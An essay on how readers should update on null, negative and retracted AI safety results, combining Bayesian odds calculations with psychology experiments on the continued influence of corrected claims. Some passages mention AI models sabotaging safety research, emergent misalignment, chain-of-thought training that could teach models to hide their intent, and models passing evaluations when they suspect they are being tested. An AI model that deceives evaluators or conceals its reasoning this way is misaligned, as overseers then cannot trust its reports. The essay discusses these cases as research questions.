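# Reporting negative and retracted AI safety findings so that readers update correctly

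## What a reader should believe after a null or withdrawn result

AI safety research studies how to keep AI systems from causing serious harm, whether through misuse or by acting in ways their developers did not intend. Researchers often find that a training method does not help or that a test for dangerous behaviour detects none, and occasionally they discover that a result they have already published rested on a flaw. Reporting these findings is useful only if readers change their minds by roughly the right amount. Working out that amount takes some simple probability theory, which has to come before any question of wording.

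Anthropic had nine instances of Claude work on a problem in which a weak AI model teaches a stronger one to judge which of two chat responses is better. The score runs from 0, where the stronger model does no better than its teacher, to 1, where it reaches its full ability. Two human researchers reached 0.23 in seven days, and the Claude instances reached 0.97 in five more days. Anthropic then tried the winning method on Claude Sonnet 4, a production model. According to The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task*, the improvement was 0.5 points, which was not statistically significant.

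A reader can get this wrong in two ways. One is to overweight the interim claim, meaning a finding from early in a project or paper that later work by the same authors weakens or overturns. This reader remembers 0.97 and forgets Sonnet 4. The other error is to dismiss the null, and here the excuse is a respectable one, since Anthropic tried only one simple evaluation method on the production model. But a weak test is still a test, and the result should cost the method some credibility. (It is just as wrong to treat the null as proof that the method cannot work on large models.)

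### Kinds of result

A *null result* comes from a study that did not detect the effect or behaviour it looked for. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) reports one from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. The researchers ran four leading models as coding assistants in a simulated AI lab and found no confirmed sabotage of safety research.

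A *negative result* is evidence that a method does not work or a claim does not hold, which is more than a failure to detect something. The researcher Alex Turner describes one on the website TurnTrout. The project used steering vectors, directions added to a model's internal activity, to push the model towards truthfulness. The vectors raised scores on TruthfulQA, a test of truthful answering, by more than 10% on one version of Google's Gemini. Plain prompting was much stronger on the next version, the vectors did not beat it, and the project ended.

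An *inconclusive result* is compatible both with no effect and with an effect large enough to matter. The Sonnet 4 result is probably inconclusive, because Anthropic suspects that how the production model expresses its preferences may have interfered. The categories overlap because "null" describes what a study found, while "negative" and "inconclusive" describe what that finding shows about the claim. A null result can be good evidence against a claim if the study was sensitive enough to detect the effect, but otherwise it settles very little.

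A *self-refuting report* contains both an interim claim and the check that overturned it. One example is *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), in which Rao, Gong and colleagues studied emergent misalignment, where a model trained on a narrow set of bad examples (here, risky financial advice) starts giving harmful answers to unrelated, harmless questions. About 40 examples of good advice seemed to cure the model lastingly. Then the team noticed that the good answers were much longer than the bad ones. When they matched the lengths, the rapid cure largely disappeared.

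A *retraction* is a statement by a journal or the authors that readers should no longer rely on an earlier finding. In August 2026, Anthropic partially retracted its February assessment that the risk from its models was very low, and it now judges that the risk at that time was low. As The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) explains, the February assessment had left out the platforms where contractors talk to the models and rate their answers, and the bioweapon filters had not been running there.

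### How far a null should move a belief

Bayes' rule gives the size of the change that a piece of evidence should make, and it is easiest to use with odds. Odds are the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false, so a 50% belief is odds of 1 and a 20% belief is odds of 1/4. The rule is then a single multiplication:

odds after the result = odds before the result × likelihood ratio

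The likelihood ratio is how probable the result is if the claim is true, divided by how probable it is if the claim is false. For a significance test two numbers fix it. One is statistical power, the probability that the study detects an effect of a stated size if the effect exists, and the other is the false-positive rate. Held, Balabdaoui and colleagues (2025), in *Balancing Evidentiary Value and Sample Size of Adaptive Designs*, carry the formulas over from medical testing:

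- significant result: power / false-positive rate
- null result: (1 − power) / (1 − false-positive rate)

If a reader gives 50% to the claim that a safeguard lowers the rate of harmful answers, and a study with 80% power and a 5% false-positive rate finds no significant effect, the reader's belief should fall to about 17%. This is because the result is 0.20/0.95, or about 0.21, times as likely if the safeguard works as if it doesn't. With 30% power, the ratio would be 0.70/0.95, or about 0.74, and the belief should fall only to about 42%. Both papers could include the same sentence about finding no significant effect. Because 0.95 is close to 1, readers can approximate the update by multiplying their prior odds by the chance that the study would have missed a real effect.

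The starting belief matters too. Someone who was 90% sure the safeguard worked should still be about 65% sure after a null result from a study with 80% power.

A null is also weaker evidence than a positive result from the same study would have been. At 80% power and a 5% false-positive rate, a significant finding multiplies the odds that an effect is real by 16, while a null divides them by a little under 5. The study would need about 94% power for a null to divide them by 16. So a reader who gives nulls less weight than positive findings is not necessarily biased, provided the discount is about this size. Low power also weakens positive findings. *The posterior probability of a null hypothesis given a statistically significant result* (2019) reports simulations with power averaging 10%, in which even a significant result barely changes what one should believe.

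How much a reader should update on a null result depends on the study's power, which readers often have to guess. Power depends on the size of the effect, so an experiment with 80% power to detect a halving of harmful answers may have very little power to detect a drop of a tenth. *The ultimate issue error in scientific inference* (2024) points out that the real power may also be lower than the calculated power. Readers therefore need judgement to choose a value even when a study reports one.

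If a test is more likely to come out positive when an effect is real than when it is not, a null result is some evidence that the effect is absent, though it may be weak evidence. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) treats inferring absence from a lack of evidence as a fallacy for safety researchers to guard against. The familiar slogan that absence of evidence is not evidence of absence is wrong if taken literally, but I suspect most people who repeat it mean only that the evidence may be weak.

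### How far a retraction should move a belief

Suppose a reader gives a claim a 20% chance, or odds of 1/4. A study then supports the claim with a likelihood ratio of 4, which raises the odds to 1 and the belief to 50%. A ratio of 4 is realistic for a published finding. *Why Most Results of Socio-Technical Security User Studies Are False* (2021) puts the median ratio for positive results in that field at 5.21, assuming a medium-sized effect. If the authors later withdraw the study, what the reader should believe depends on what the authors have learned.

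| What the reader learns | Odds | Belief |
|---|---|---|
| The study stands | 1/4 × 4 = 1 | 50% |
| A flaw halves the study's likelihood ratio | 1/4 × 2 = 1/2 | 33% |
| The study was uninformative | 1/4 × 1 = 1/4 | 20% |
| The study was uninformative, and a better test points the other way with ratio 1/4 | 1/4 × 1/4 = 1/16 | 6% |

If the study was uninformative, the reader's estimate should be 20%, the same as if the study had never appeared. Only the better test justifies lowering it to 6%.

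The philosopher John Pollock distinguished undercutting defeaters, which take away a reason for believing something, from rebutting defeaters, which are reasons for believing it is false. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Defeaters in Epistemology* gives an example of the first kind. A visitor to a factory sees widgets that look red on an assembly line, and the superintendent explains that red lamps are shining on them. The visitor has lost the reason for thinking the widgets are red, but they may still be red.

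Many withdrawals in and around AI safety are undercutting, meaning that they remove support for a claim without showing that it is false. *Rethinking the Cybersecurity Arms Race* (Siegel, Zeijlemaker and colleagues, 2025) put the share of ransomware attacks driven by AI at 80%. Security researchers objected strongly, and MIT Sloan, which had published the paper, took it down and promised a revised version (Techzine, *Report on AI-driven ransomware gave misleading picture*). The withdrawal does not show that such attacks are rare, so a reader should go back to whatever they thought before the paper came out. The experts cited in TechRadar's *Well, that is awkward* found the claim ridiculous, and a reader who trusts them has a reason to lower their estimate further, but that reason would be just as good if MIT had left the paper up.

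Sometimes later research supports a claim even though the original study was discredited. *Retractions* (Gonçalves, Libgober and Willis, 2025) mentions a paper on how personal contact changes people's opinions that was based on fabricated data. David Broockman and Joshua Kalla later ran a real experiment, published in 2016, and found support for one of the paper's key hypotheses.

The size of the drop also depends on how much the reader's conclusion relied on the lost evidence. *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT*, an article from the safety lab Redwood Research, discusses a training error involving the chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before it answers. In about 8% of training episodes for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic accidentally exposed this reasoning to the signal that rewards or penalises the model. Such training can teach a model to write harmless-looking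 reasoning, so clean reasoning is now weaker evidence of good intentions, though not evidence of bad ones. Redwood Research acknowledges that Anthropic's risk report did not rely much on this evidence, so the error should not change a reader's overall estimate of the risk much.

Some notices should change a reader's beliefs very little. The journal *Science* flagged a study that found AI chatbots help talk people out of conspiracy theories, after its authors reported problems in their analysis. Their reanalysis matches the original in direction, statistical significance and size, according to Retraction Watch's *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*. If the journal's own review bears that out, the likelihood ratio is about the same as before. Fraud should change beliefs the most, because it also gives readers grounds to doubt other work by the same people.

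### Why readers confuse the two cases

An undercut claim is easy to confuse with a rebutted one, because belief should fall in both cases and a notice that the authors "no longer stand by" a finding fits either. The arithmetic is also easy to get wrong. Suppose a reader at 50% hears about the better test, with its ratio of 1/4, but never removes the effect of the withdrawn study. The reader ends up at 20%, which would be correct if the study had only been withdrawn but is more than three times too high here.

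Readers also find it harder to disregard a retracted study than to take in a new one. Gonçalves and colleagues had people guess a hidden colour from a series of coloured balls, some of which were noise. Learning that an earlier blue ball was noise should shift a guess as far as drawing a new yellow one, but it shifted people's guesses about 50% less. The researchers' explanation is that a retraction is informative only through the evidence it retracts, so people have to work out what they would have thought without that evidence.

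Language models can make the opposite mistake and drop a conclusion that the remaining evidence still supports. Park, Lim and Choi (2026), in *Do Language Models Rethink After Retraction?*, told ten open-weight models to choose the candidate who had priority, or the one with the highest score if nobody did. All ten began with the right answer. The researchers then withdrew the priority. When the remaining scores called for a different candidate, the models were right 93.1% of the time. When the original candidate also had the highest score, so the answer should not have changed, they were right only 46.7% of the time. Having the models write out some brief reasoning raised the 46.7% to 74.5%. The largest of these models has 32 billion parameters, so the strongest current systems may well do better.

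Authors can spare readers most of this by stating which case applies, and they are usually the only people who know. This may take more than one sentence, because a single paper can call for several different updates. In Rao and colleagues' paper, the mismatch in length weakens the evidence that a few good examples cure a misaligned model. When the team matched the lengths, they could misalign the cured model again, which is evidence against the claim that the cure lasts. They did reproduce emergent misalignment itself, though they think earlier work overstated how robust it is. All three updates rest mainly on a single base model.

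### What a misreading costs

A null result in AI safety can be good news, such as finding no dangerous behaviour, or bad news, such as finding that a safeguard did not help. Suppose that after reading one of each, a reader sees a 17% chance that the model will sabotage its users' work and a 17% chance that the safeguard works. That is a reason to keep the model away from anything important, and a fair reason to spend the safeguard money on something else. The same probability justifies nearly opposite actions because wrongly trusting the model would do far more harm than wrongly giving up on the safeguard. Navaie makes this asymmetry central, arguing that the burden of proof falls on whoever says that a system is safe because some of the harms would be irreversible.

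Navaie warns that a pass may itself be evidence of deception. That holds only if a dangerous model is more likely to pass than a harmless one, which seems a lot to assume about most tests. The more common worry is that a dangerous model that suspects it is being tested will pass about as often as a harmless one. The likelihood ratio is then close to 1, so a null result should reassure readers very little.

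With safeguards, dismissing a null result means continuing to rely on a protection that does nothing, while reading too much into it means giving up on an approach that might have worked. Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* describes how, after a null result on Sonnet 4, the company again had Claude look for training methods, this time against common failures such as deception. The best method stayed effective on a model 4.5 times larger, according to the accompanying technical report. The tasks were different, so the Sonnet 4 result still counts against the original method, but it was never good evidence that what automated researchers find on small models fails on larger ones.

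## Why a withdrawn claim keeps influencing readers

A person can understand and believe a retraction and still reason as though the withdrawn claim were partly true. Psychologists call this the continued influence effect. Some readers never hear about a retraction, which probably explains some of the citations that retracted papers still receive, but that is a separate problem. In experiments on continued influence, everyone in the corrected group reads the correction, and many can repeat it afterwards.

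### The standard experiment

Wilkes and Leatherbarrow ran the first of these experiments, and in 1994 Johnson and Seifert published an influential one about a fire. *Did he or didn't he?* (Mickelberg, Walker and colleagues, 2025) describes a version of the fire experiment in which participants read a report that blames a warehouse fire on the negligent storage of flammable materials. A later passage withdraws that explanation. Participants then answer questions such as why the fire spread so quickly, and they often still mention the flammable materials.

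Researchers ask these questions indirectly because people asked outright whether the materials had caused the fire could simply repeat the correction. An indirect question shows what they rely on when they are thinking about something else. Wong, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Real-time processing of misinformation and its correction*, give another example, which is whether it would be appropriate to punish someone for a fire that a report first attributed to arson.

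A retraction usually makes people rely on the false claim less than they would have without one. If the retraction only removes support for the claim, Bayes' rule implies that they should end up believing the same as people who never saw the claim. In most of these experiments, they still rely on it more than those people do.

Withdrawn claims don't always keep influencing people. Mickelberg and colleagues had participants form an impression of a man from 27 statements about him, including one nasty one, such as that he had an affair with his best friend's wife. When a later statement retracted it, participants in two of the three experiments discounted it completely. The researchers had even added a detail that made the accusation more coherent, because they suspected that a claim is harder to dislodge when it fits with everything else. Claims about what caused an event seem harder to correct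 than claims about a stranger's behaviour, but nobody can yet predict very well which claims will persist.

Thorough corrections can also last. Greene and Murphy (2023), in *Debriefing works*, went back to 1,547 people a week after showing them invented COVID-19 stories, such as one about chilli peppers slowing the virus, and then explaining in detail that the stories were false. Belief in the stories had declined, and their small effects on people's health plans had disappeared. The researchers were unwilling to leave anyone uncorrected during the pandemic in mid-2020, so they had no comparison group that went without the explanation. Some of the decline may therefore be ordinary forgetting.

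### Failing to update or failing to remember

There are two main explanations of the effect, and both could be right.

On the *model-updating account*, readers build a mental model of an event as they read, and the stated cause connects its parts. If a report withdraws the stated cause of a fire, for example, readers still know the fire happened but can no longer explain it. People find this uncomfortable, so they may keep a complete model with a false cause. This would explain why a retraction works better when it supplies a different cause, although the original claim often keeps some influence even then.

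According to the *retrieval-failure account*, the claim and its correction are both in memory. The claim comes to mind automatically, but remembering that it was withdrawn takes effort and sometimes fails. In support of this account, a withdrawn claim influences people more when it is more familiar and when they remember the retraction less well.

The evidence for model updating used to be indirect, because researchers had not measured anyone's mental model. *The continued influence effect and situation models* (Hey, Schaper and Bayen, 2026) reports an attempt to do so with 435 people, who read about a waterworks that shut down after dead fish appeared in a river. One reporter in the story accused a pharmaceutical company of dumping toxic waste, and another later said there was no evidence against the company. After each statement, participants answered nine questions about their understanding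 of the situation, and the researchers scored how far the answers relied on the dumping story. After a 45-minute delay, participants rated their agreement with statements such as that the company should take responsibility.

Each reporter was either a journalist with a record of accuracy or a blogger who had misled people before. Half the participants learned this just before they read the reporter's statement, and the others learned it only after they had read the statement and answered the nine questions. By the final test, everyone had known about both reporters for a long time. If people form their judgements at the end, from whatever they can remember, the reporters' credibility should have mattered in both groups.

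The credibility of the accuser and the corrector had a detectable effect only on participants who knew about it in time. For them, a credible accuser increased the accusation's lasting influence, and a credible corrector reduced it by about the same amount. Participants whose understanding still relied more on the dumping story just after the retraction tended to agree more with the accusation later (a correlation of 0.57).

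This is good evidence that much of the damage happens during reading. But the correlation is weaker evidence than it looks, because the nine questions and the final statements cover the same event and are bound to overlap. Hey and colleagues also randomised the reporters' credibility but not the mental models, and they used a single news story. They think it possible but unlikely that the participants who learned about the reporters late simply failed to recall what they had learned.

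One result does not fit a simple version of the account. Among participants who knew the reporters' credibility in time, understanding before the retraction predicted final judgements about as well as understanding after it. Hey and colleagues infer that the retraction created a second version of the model and left the first accessible. *Can illustrating updated information help prevent the activation of outdated information?* makes a similar point about research on text comprehension, where outdated information may remain accessible after a reader has taken in the update. If both versions survive, a reader's judgement depends on which one comes to mind, so the explanation must also include memory.

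Careless reading is probably not the main reason a withdrawn claim keeps influencing readers. Wong and colleagues tracked the eye movements of 74 students and found that the students put more effort into reading corrective information, so they evidently noticed it. Better readers also showed a larger drop in reliance on the false claim, perhaps because revising a mental model is a reading skill, or because they remember corrections better.

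### A retracted psychology study

Instead of a warehouse fire, the psychologist Tobias Greitemeyer used a real scientific article, by Lawrence Sanna and colleagues, which had reported that people are more helpful when they are physically higher up. For example, people riding up an escalator supposedly gave more to charity than people riding down. The journal retracted the article because the data were fabricated.

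In *The Undead Findings are Among Us*, Zwaan describes how Greitemeyer divided participants into three groups. Two groups read a summary of the findings and the third did not. Everyone rated how far height and helpfulness were related, then wrote down any ideas they had about the relationship. One of the two groups that had read the summary then learned that the data were fabricated, that the article had been retracted and that there was no scientific evidence for the link. Finally, everyone rated the relationship again.

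Among people who had read the summary, learning about the retraction lowered belief in the link. But those who knew of the retraction still believed in the link more than people who had never read about the study.

The participants who had thought of more explanations for the link also believed in it more after the retraction. Greitemeyer and Sagioglou (2015), in *Does Exonerating an Accused Researcher Restore the Researcher’s Credibility?*, cite an older result by Davies that fits this finding. People who neither came up with an explanation for an outcome nor received one dropped the belief once they learned the outcome was fictitious. People can easily keep believing an explanation after the data that prompted it is withdrawn. Someone who read the interim claim in *An Emergent Mirage*, that about 40 examples of good advice cure a misaligned model, may have thought of a plausible reason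 why so few would be enough. Learning that the good answers were longer than the bad ones does not refute that reason.

Greitemeyer's experiment is weak evidence, however. It had 155 participants, and the crucial difference between those who knew of the retraction and those who had never heard of the study was barely significant (p = 0.045). The two averages were +0.34 and −0.29, so neither group had much of an opinion. A commenter on Zwaan's article calculated a Bayes factor of about 1. This means the data are about as likely if the retraction worked completely as if it did not, averaging over the sizes the effect might have. On its own, the experiment should hardly change what anyone believes about retracted papers. The participants were also psychology students who read only a summary. Zwaan thinks researchers who had read the whole paper might be better at inventing explanations, but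 also more alert to the retraction.

A later experiment found no lasting influence from a withdrawn claim. Greitemeyer and Sagioglou told some participants that Sanna had been accused of misconduct, then told some of these that the accusation had proved false. On a scale from −5 to +5, Sanna's rating rose from −0.16 to +1.85 after the correction, no lower than the +1.63 from people who had heard no accusation. The researchers had expected some of the damage to remain. It may not have remained because participants did not write down explanations for the accusation, as Greitemeyer's earlier participants did for the link with height.

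### A retraction with nothing to doubt

In the experiments so far, it is hard to say exactly how much a reader should change their mind, and participants might have forgotten something or doubted the correction. The coloured-ball experiment by Gonçalves and colleagues avoids most of these problems because its rules determine the right answer at every step.

The computer picks a "truth ball", which is blue or yellow with equal probability, and puts it in a box with four "noise balls", two of each colour. Participants see balls drawn one at a time, with replacement, and estimate the probability that the truth ball is yellow. They see each ball's colour but not whether it is the truth ball. The box holds three yellow balls if the truth ball is yellow and two if it is blue, so a yellow draw has a likelihood ratio of 3/2 in favour of yellow, and a blue draw has a ratio of 2/3.

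After two draws, participants either see another one or learn whether a randomly chosen earlier ball was noise. Suppose the first ball was yellow and the second blue:

| What the participant has seen | Odds on yellow | Correct belief |
|---|---|---|
| Yellow | 3/2 | 60% |
| Yellow, blue | 3/2 × 2/3 = 1 | 50% |
| Yellow, blue, then another yellow | 1 × 3/2 = 3/2 | 60% |
| Yellow, blue, then news that the blue ball was noise | 3/2 | 60% |

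The last two rows should produce the same belief. Participants gave estimates after every step for 32 rounds, and more accurate estimates raised their chance of a bonus. A new ball moved their estimates by 7.4 percentage points on average. An equivalent retraction moved them by 3.7 points less, the shortfall of about 50%. After a retraction, their estimates were still 3.2 points away from where they would have been if the retracted ball had never appeared.

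Forgetting cannot explain the shortfall in updating, because all the draws stayed on the screen, and neither can wishful thinking, because nobody had a stake in the colour of a ball. Ordinary confirmation bias doesn't fit either, because participants gave extra weight to new balls that supported what they already thought but showed the opposite bias with retractions. The shortfall was, if anything, slightly larger among people who had clearly understood the instructions.

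Gonçalves and colleagues attribute the shortfall to complexity, since processing a retraction takes the extra step of combining it with the evidence it retracts. Their measurements fit this explanation. Participants took up to a tenth longer to answer after retractions than after equivalent new draws, and their estimates had larger errors and were less consistent.

The explanation also implies that retracting the most recent ball should be easier, and it was. The shortfall was then 35–40%, compared with 50–55% for retractions in general. If someone has seen a blue ball and then a yellow one, and learns that the yellow one was noise, they can go back to the estimate they gave one step earlier. If the blue one was noise, they have to work out what they would have thought after seeing only a yellow ball, a situation they were never in. A reader who has since absorbed several follow-up papers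 to a withdrawn safety result faces this harder task. (What counts here is how much evidence has arrived in between, which may not be the same as how much time has passed.)

Another version of the experiment fits this explanation poorly. Participants saw one ball and then, in some rounds, learned that it was noise, so they only had to return their estimate to 50%. The shortfall was still similar to that in the main experiment. Gonçalves and colleagues warn against comparing the two directly, but if the explanation were right, one would have expected a clearer improvement.

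Instructions didn't help much either. Some participants read with each retraction that a noise ball carries no information and that they should ignore having seen it, but their estimates were not significantly better. Participants also gave too little weight to the next ball after a retraction. So when researchers withdraw a result and offer a better test in its place, readers may give too little weight to both the withdrawal and the new test.

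### Stories and bare verdicts

How much a false claim keeps influencing readers also depends on how it was presented. In *Learning From False Stories*, Musolff, Roth and Zimmermann (2026) asked 1,500 people to estimate the share of analysts who rated each of four invented companies positively. Every share was equally likely at the start, so the best first guess was 50%. For each company, participants then learned whether one analyst thought it was good or bad, either alone or with a short story that, for example, praised the company's exceptional leaders and strong culture.

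Participants knew there was an even chance that the analyst's verdict was about a different company. They made an estimate, found out whether the verdict was relevant, and estimated again. If it was irrelevant, the right estimate was 50% again.

After an irrelevant verdict without a story, estimates stayed 1.3 percentage points away from 50%, in the direction of the verdict. With a story they stayed 4.2 points away. Musolff and colleagues then varied how and when participants received the correction, and in one case the story itself:

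| Version of the experiment | Verdict alone | Verdict with story | Extra effect of the story |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main experiment | 1.3 | 4.2 | 2.9 |
| Correction on the same screen as the question | 0.1 | 2.3 | 2.2 |
| Participants confirm they have read the correction | −0.1 | 4.3 | 4.4 |
| No estimate before the correction | 1.0 | 3.9 | 2.9 |
| Correction comes before the verdict | 0.5 | 3.5 | 3.1 |
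| Neutral story | 0.8 | 1.7 | 0.9 |

Most surprisingly, a story still moved participants by 3.5 points when the correction came first and they already knew the story was about another company. They had no earlier belief to revise, so a failure to update cannot be the cause.

Musolff and colleagues suggest that a story makes people imagine the company. A glowing description brings other good companies to mind, which shifts the reader's background guess before they weigh the verdict. Readers who learn that the verdict is irrelevant can discard it, but they do not undo the shift. In a further experiment, participants reported more vivid mental images after a false story than after a false verdict alone. When they described the company aloud, the emotional tone of their voices, as rated by a program, also followed the direction of the false information about twice as strongly after a story. They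 were also slightly more confident in their estimates, although the estimates were less accurate.

Most of the effect came from people who admitted the story had influenced them, so knowing about the influence was not enough to remove it. Those who denied using the story still moved by about 1 point.

These results are evidence against complexity as the explanation for the extra effect of stories, since that effect remained when there was no retraction to process. But they don't refute Gonçalves and colleagues' account of the experiment with coloured balls, which involved no stories. Retractions are probably hard to reason about, and vivid claims probably also have a lasting effect that reasoning doesn't change.

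The result for neutral stories is less certain than the paper suggests. These stories kept the analyst's verdict but surrounded it with dull facts, such as that the company sells software and charges its clients on a recurring basis. Musolff and colleagues say in their abstract that neutral wording eliminates the effect. They found an extra effect of 0.9 points that was not statistically significant, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.7 to 2.4. The neutral stories appeared only as text, and the extra effect of evaluative text stories in the main experiment was 2.4 points, the same as the top of that interval. The data are therefore compatible with no effect and, barely, with the full effect. Judging by the two standard errors, the difference between neutral and evaluative stories could also be chance. Neutral wording probably weakens the effect, but this result is closer to inconclusive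 than to evidence that the effect is absent.

The experiments also don't establish that withdrawn numbers are harmless. Musolff and colleagues call the verdict on its own "quantitative", but it is one analyst's opinion that a company is good or bad, which has little in common with a striking benchmark score. The comparison does suggest that a withdrawn safety finding will have more lasting influence if it came with a memorable account of a model scheming against its users than if it came as a plain failure rate, though nobody in these experiments read about AI.

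These effects are all a few points on a 100-point scale, measured with short, generic stories about invented companies. Musolff and colleagues argue that such stories give the effect little chance to appear. This is plausible, but it doesn't show how much larger the effect is for claims people care about.

### When continued influence is reasonable

Some of what psychologists count as continued influence may be reasonable, because a reader who doubts a retraction should keep some of the belief it was meant to remove.

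The reader in the previous section gave a claim a 20% chance and raised that to 50% after a study supported it. Suppose the authors then withdraw the study as uninformative. If the reader is certain the withdrawal is right, the belief should return to 20%. If the reader thinks there is a one-in-four chance that the study was sound, the belief should be 0.75 × 20% + 0.25 × 50%, or 27.5%. In an experiment, the extra 7.5 points would look like continued influence.

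Readers seem to respond to this kind of doubt. *Sustaining corrected beliefs in false news headlines over time* lists source credibility and people's willingness to accept a retraction among the factors that change the size of the effect. A reader might also treat even a discredited source as slight evidence for its claim. Another commenter on Zwaan's article points out that Diederik Stapel, a psychologist who fabricated data on a large scale, said he made up results his field already expected. A claim chosen by a successful fraudster may therefore be a little more plausible than one picked at random.

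How far a retraction should change a belief also depends on how someone chose what to retract. Gonçalves and colleagues' participants knew that the computer picked a ball to check at random. Suppose a checker instead looks at all the balls and always exposes a noise ball if there is one. Two yellow draws justify a belief of 69% that the truth ball is yellow. If a random check shows that the second ball was noise, the belief should fall to 60%. If the deliberate checker exposes it, the belief should fall only to 67%, because the first ball is more likely to be the truth ball if the checker passed over it. Someone who barely changed their mind in this case would be reasoning correctly. Similarly, when investigators go through a research group's papers and withdraw only the faulty ones, the remaining papers deserve a little more trust than before.

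The continued influence effect in an ordinary experiment with a news report may be partly rational, and it is hard to say how large that part is. But rationality can't be the whole explanation. Gonçalves and colleagues' participants had no reason to doubt that a ball was noise, and the checks were random. Musolff and colleagues' participants had to pass a comprehension test that covered ignoring irrelevant information, and the right answer was 50% regardless of how the analyst's verdict reached them. A rational reader who learned late that an accusation came from an unreliable blogger would discount it then, but Hey and colleagues' participants apparently did not.

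### Whether corrections backfire

Gonçalves and colleagues note that later studies have mostly failed to replicate the backfire effect, in which a correction strengthens the belief it was meant to remove. The effect became well known after Nyhan and Reifler reported in 2010 that some people believed more firmly that Iraq had possessed weapons of mass destruction after they read a correction. If corrections could backfire in this way, researchers would have a reason to withdraw claims quietly.

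Wong and colleagues find little support in earlier research for the worry that a correction, which has to repeat the false claim, makes that claim more familiar and perhaps more believable. In that research, corrections that reminded readers of the original claim tended to reduce its influence further. Corrections in the other experiments also reduced belief in the false claim, though not always by enough. In Hey and colleagues' experiment, agreement with the accusation against a pharmaceutical company fell on all nine questions after the retraction. Greitemeyer's students believed the escalator finding less once they knew that the data were fabricated.

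## How to order and word a report whose first finding failed

Corrections seldom backfire, so researchers can repeat a failed finding when they withdraw it. Much of the advice psychologists have tested is about order, such as whether to state the false claim or the truth first, but order makes little difference as long as people read the whole correction. It matters much more whether the correction names the claim it withdraws and gives readers something to believe instead.

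The participants in the experiments described here were mostly students and online volunteers, and they read about accidents, health myths and the news. None of the experiments tested readers of AI safety papers. Researchers reading in their own field know more and probably care more about understanding a paper correctly, but they also skim, which is harder to do in an experiment. The large effects below probably apply to readers of AI safety papers too, but the small ones may not.

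### Naming the claim and replacing it

Kan, Pizzonia and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring factors that mitigate the continued influence of misinformation*, had students read a series of short messages about a minibus accident. An early message said the passengers were elderly, and a later one corrected this. Some corrections mentioned the elderly passengers, while others said only that the initial information about the passengers was wrong. Some also said who the passengers really were, namely schoolchildren on their way home from a field trip. A second experiment used a burglary story with a false report that thieves had taken a minivan. About ten minutes later, participants answered questions about the story, including one that asked directly about the false claim. These are the shares who still endorsed it:

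| Correction | "The passengers were elderly" | "The minivan was stolen" |
|---|---|---|
| Vague, no replacement | 95.6% | 66.0% |
| Names the claim, no replacement | 38.1% | 2.3% |
| Vague, with replacement | 4.9% | 14.6% |
| Names the claim, with replacement | 6.7% | 2.4% |

Among participants who read no correction of the minibus story, 96.7% said the passengers were elderly, so the vague correction on its own had almost no effect. Readers who learn only that some information about the passengers was wrong can't know that the error was in the passengers' age. The note "An earlier version of this paper contained an error in Section 4" is just as vague, and readers who don't compare the two versions will go on believing what they read in Section 4.

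Replacing the claim also helped with indirect questions. In the minibus experiment, participants mentioned elderly passengers in an average of 0.81 of their six answers if the correction named the claim, and 0.20 if it also gave the replacement. In the burglary experiment, people who read the fullest correction mentioned the minivan no more often than people who had never heard it was stolen. Kan and colleagues point out that corrections rarely succeed this completely.

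When an AI safety finding fails, the replacement explanation is whatever produced the original observation. For the apparent cure in *An Emergent Mirage*, it was the length of the good answers. Explaining how the researchers made the mistake is no substitute. Connor Desai and Reimers (2022), in *Does explaining the origins of misinformation improve the effectiveness of a given correction?*, tested this with the warehouse fire story. Some of their 365 participants read a plain correction, and others read one that also said the person behind the false claim had made an honest mistake or had lied. People who saw no correction mentioned the false cause 2.9 times as often as those who read the plain correction, 3.3 times as often as those told of a mistake, and 2.8 times as often as those told of a lie. The researchers found no evidence that the three corrections differed in effectiveness.

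That result is uncertain, because the estimates are compatible with the honest-mistake explanation cutting mentions of the false cause by 44% or raising them by 32%. A second experiment also found no benefit, but it had only about 20 people per group. Connor Desai and Reimers suggest that a physical explanation of why the claim was wrong might work better than a story about someone's error. This would fit with Kan and colleagues' results, and it gives authors a reason to write "the lies in our data were longer" instead of "we made an error in our analysis".

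Authors who don't know what produced the original observation should say so. A wrong guess would replace one interim claim with another, and readers may hold on to it because it seems to explain the observation.

### How much detail to give

*Debunking* (Chan, Jones and colleagues, 2017) combined results from 6,878 participants. False claims shifted people's answers by 2.4 to 3.1 standard deviations, a measure of how much answers ordinarily vary. Corrections shifted them back by 1.1 to 1.3. Corrected participants' answers still differed by 0.75 to 1.06 standard deviations from those of people who had never seen the claim.

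More detailed corrections had larger effects, but Chan and colleagues were surprised to find that more of the false belief also persisted after them. This looks like a reason to keep corrections short, but it probably isn't. Suppose people who read only a false claim score 10 for relying on it, people who also read a correction score 4, and people who never saw the claim score 1. The correction has removed 6 points and 3 persist. These always add up to 9, which is the effect of the claim itself, so a more detailed correction can't increase both. If both are larger in the studies with detailed corrections, the likeliest reason is that those studies used more persuasive claims to begin with. (The sum need not hold exactly in a pooled analysis, since many experiments lack a group that never saw the claim.)

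Experiments that randomly assign the amount of detail provide better evidence. *You're Definitely Wrong, Maybe* (2021) reports one with 2,228 people who had said they would share a false story. They received a simple or detailed explanation of why it was false, in direct or hedged language, and neither the level of detail nor the hedging made much difference. However, *Effective mitigation of the belief perseverance bias after the retraction of misinformation* summarises earlier research in which long refutations seemed to work better than short ones, and refutations better than bare retractions.

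Kathleen Hall Jamieson, one of Chan's co-authors, goes too far in the Association for Psychological Science's *Counterarguments Are Critical to Debunking Misinformation* when she calls a simple statement that something is false, or a brief explanation, "largely ineffective". Connor Desai and Reimers' plain correction removed about two-thirds of the references to the false cause in one story and nearly all of them in a second, about a van crash. It is sensible to include the detail that explains the original observation and not to worry much about the rest. Authors can also hedge as much as their evidence requires, since hedging seems to weaken a correction only slightly.

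### Whether to repeat the failed claim

Some researchers have recommended corrections that give only the truth, because they worry that repeating a false claim makes it more familiar. *Sustaining corrected beliefs in false news headlines over time* describes two experiments that compared types of correction. Participants rated how true some headlines seemed, then saw corrections that repeated the false detail with a label, gave the true detail with a label, or did both. They rated the headlines again immediately and once more after a week or a month.

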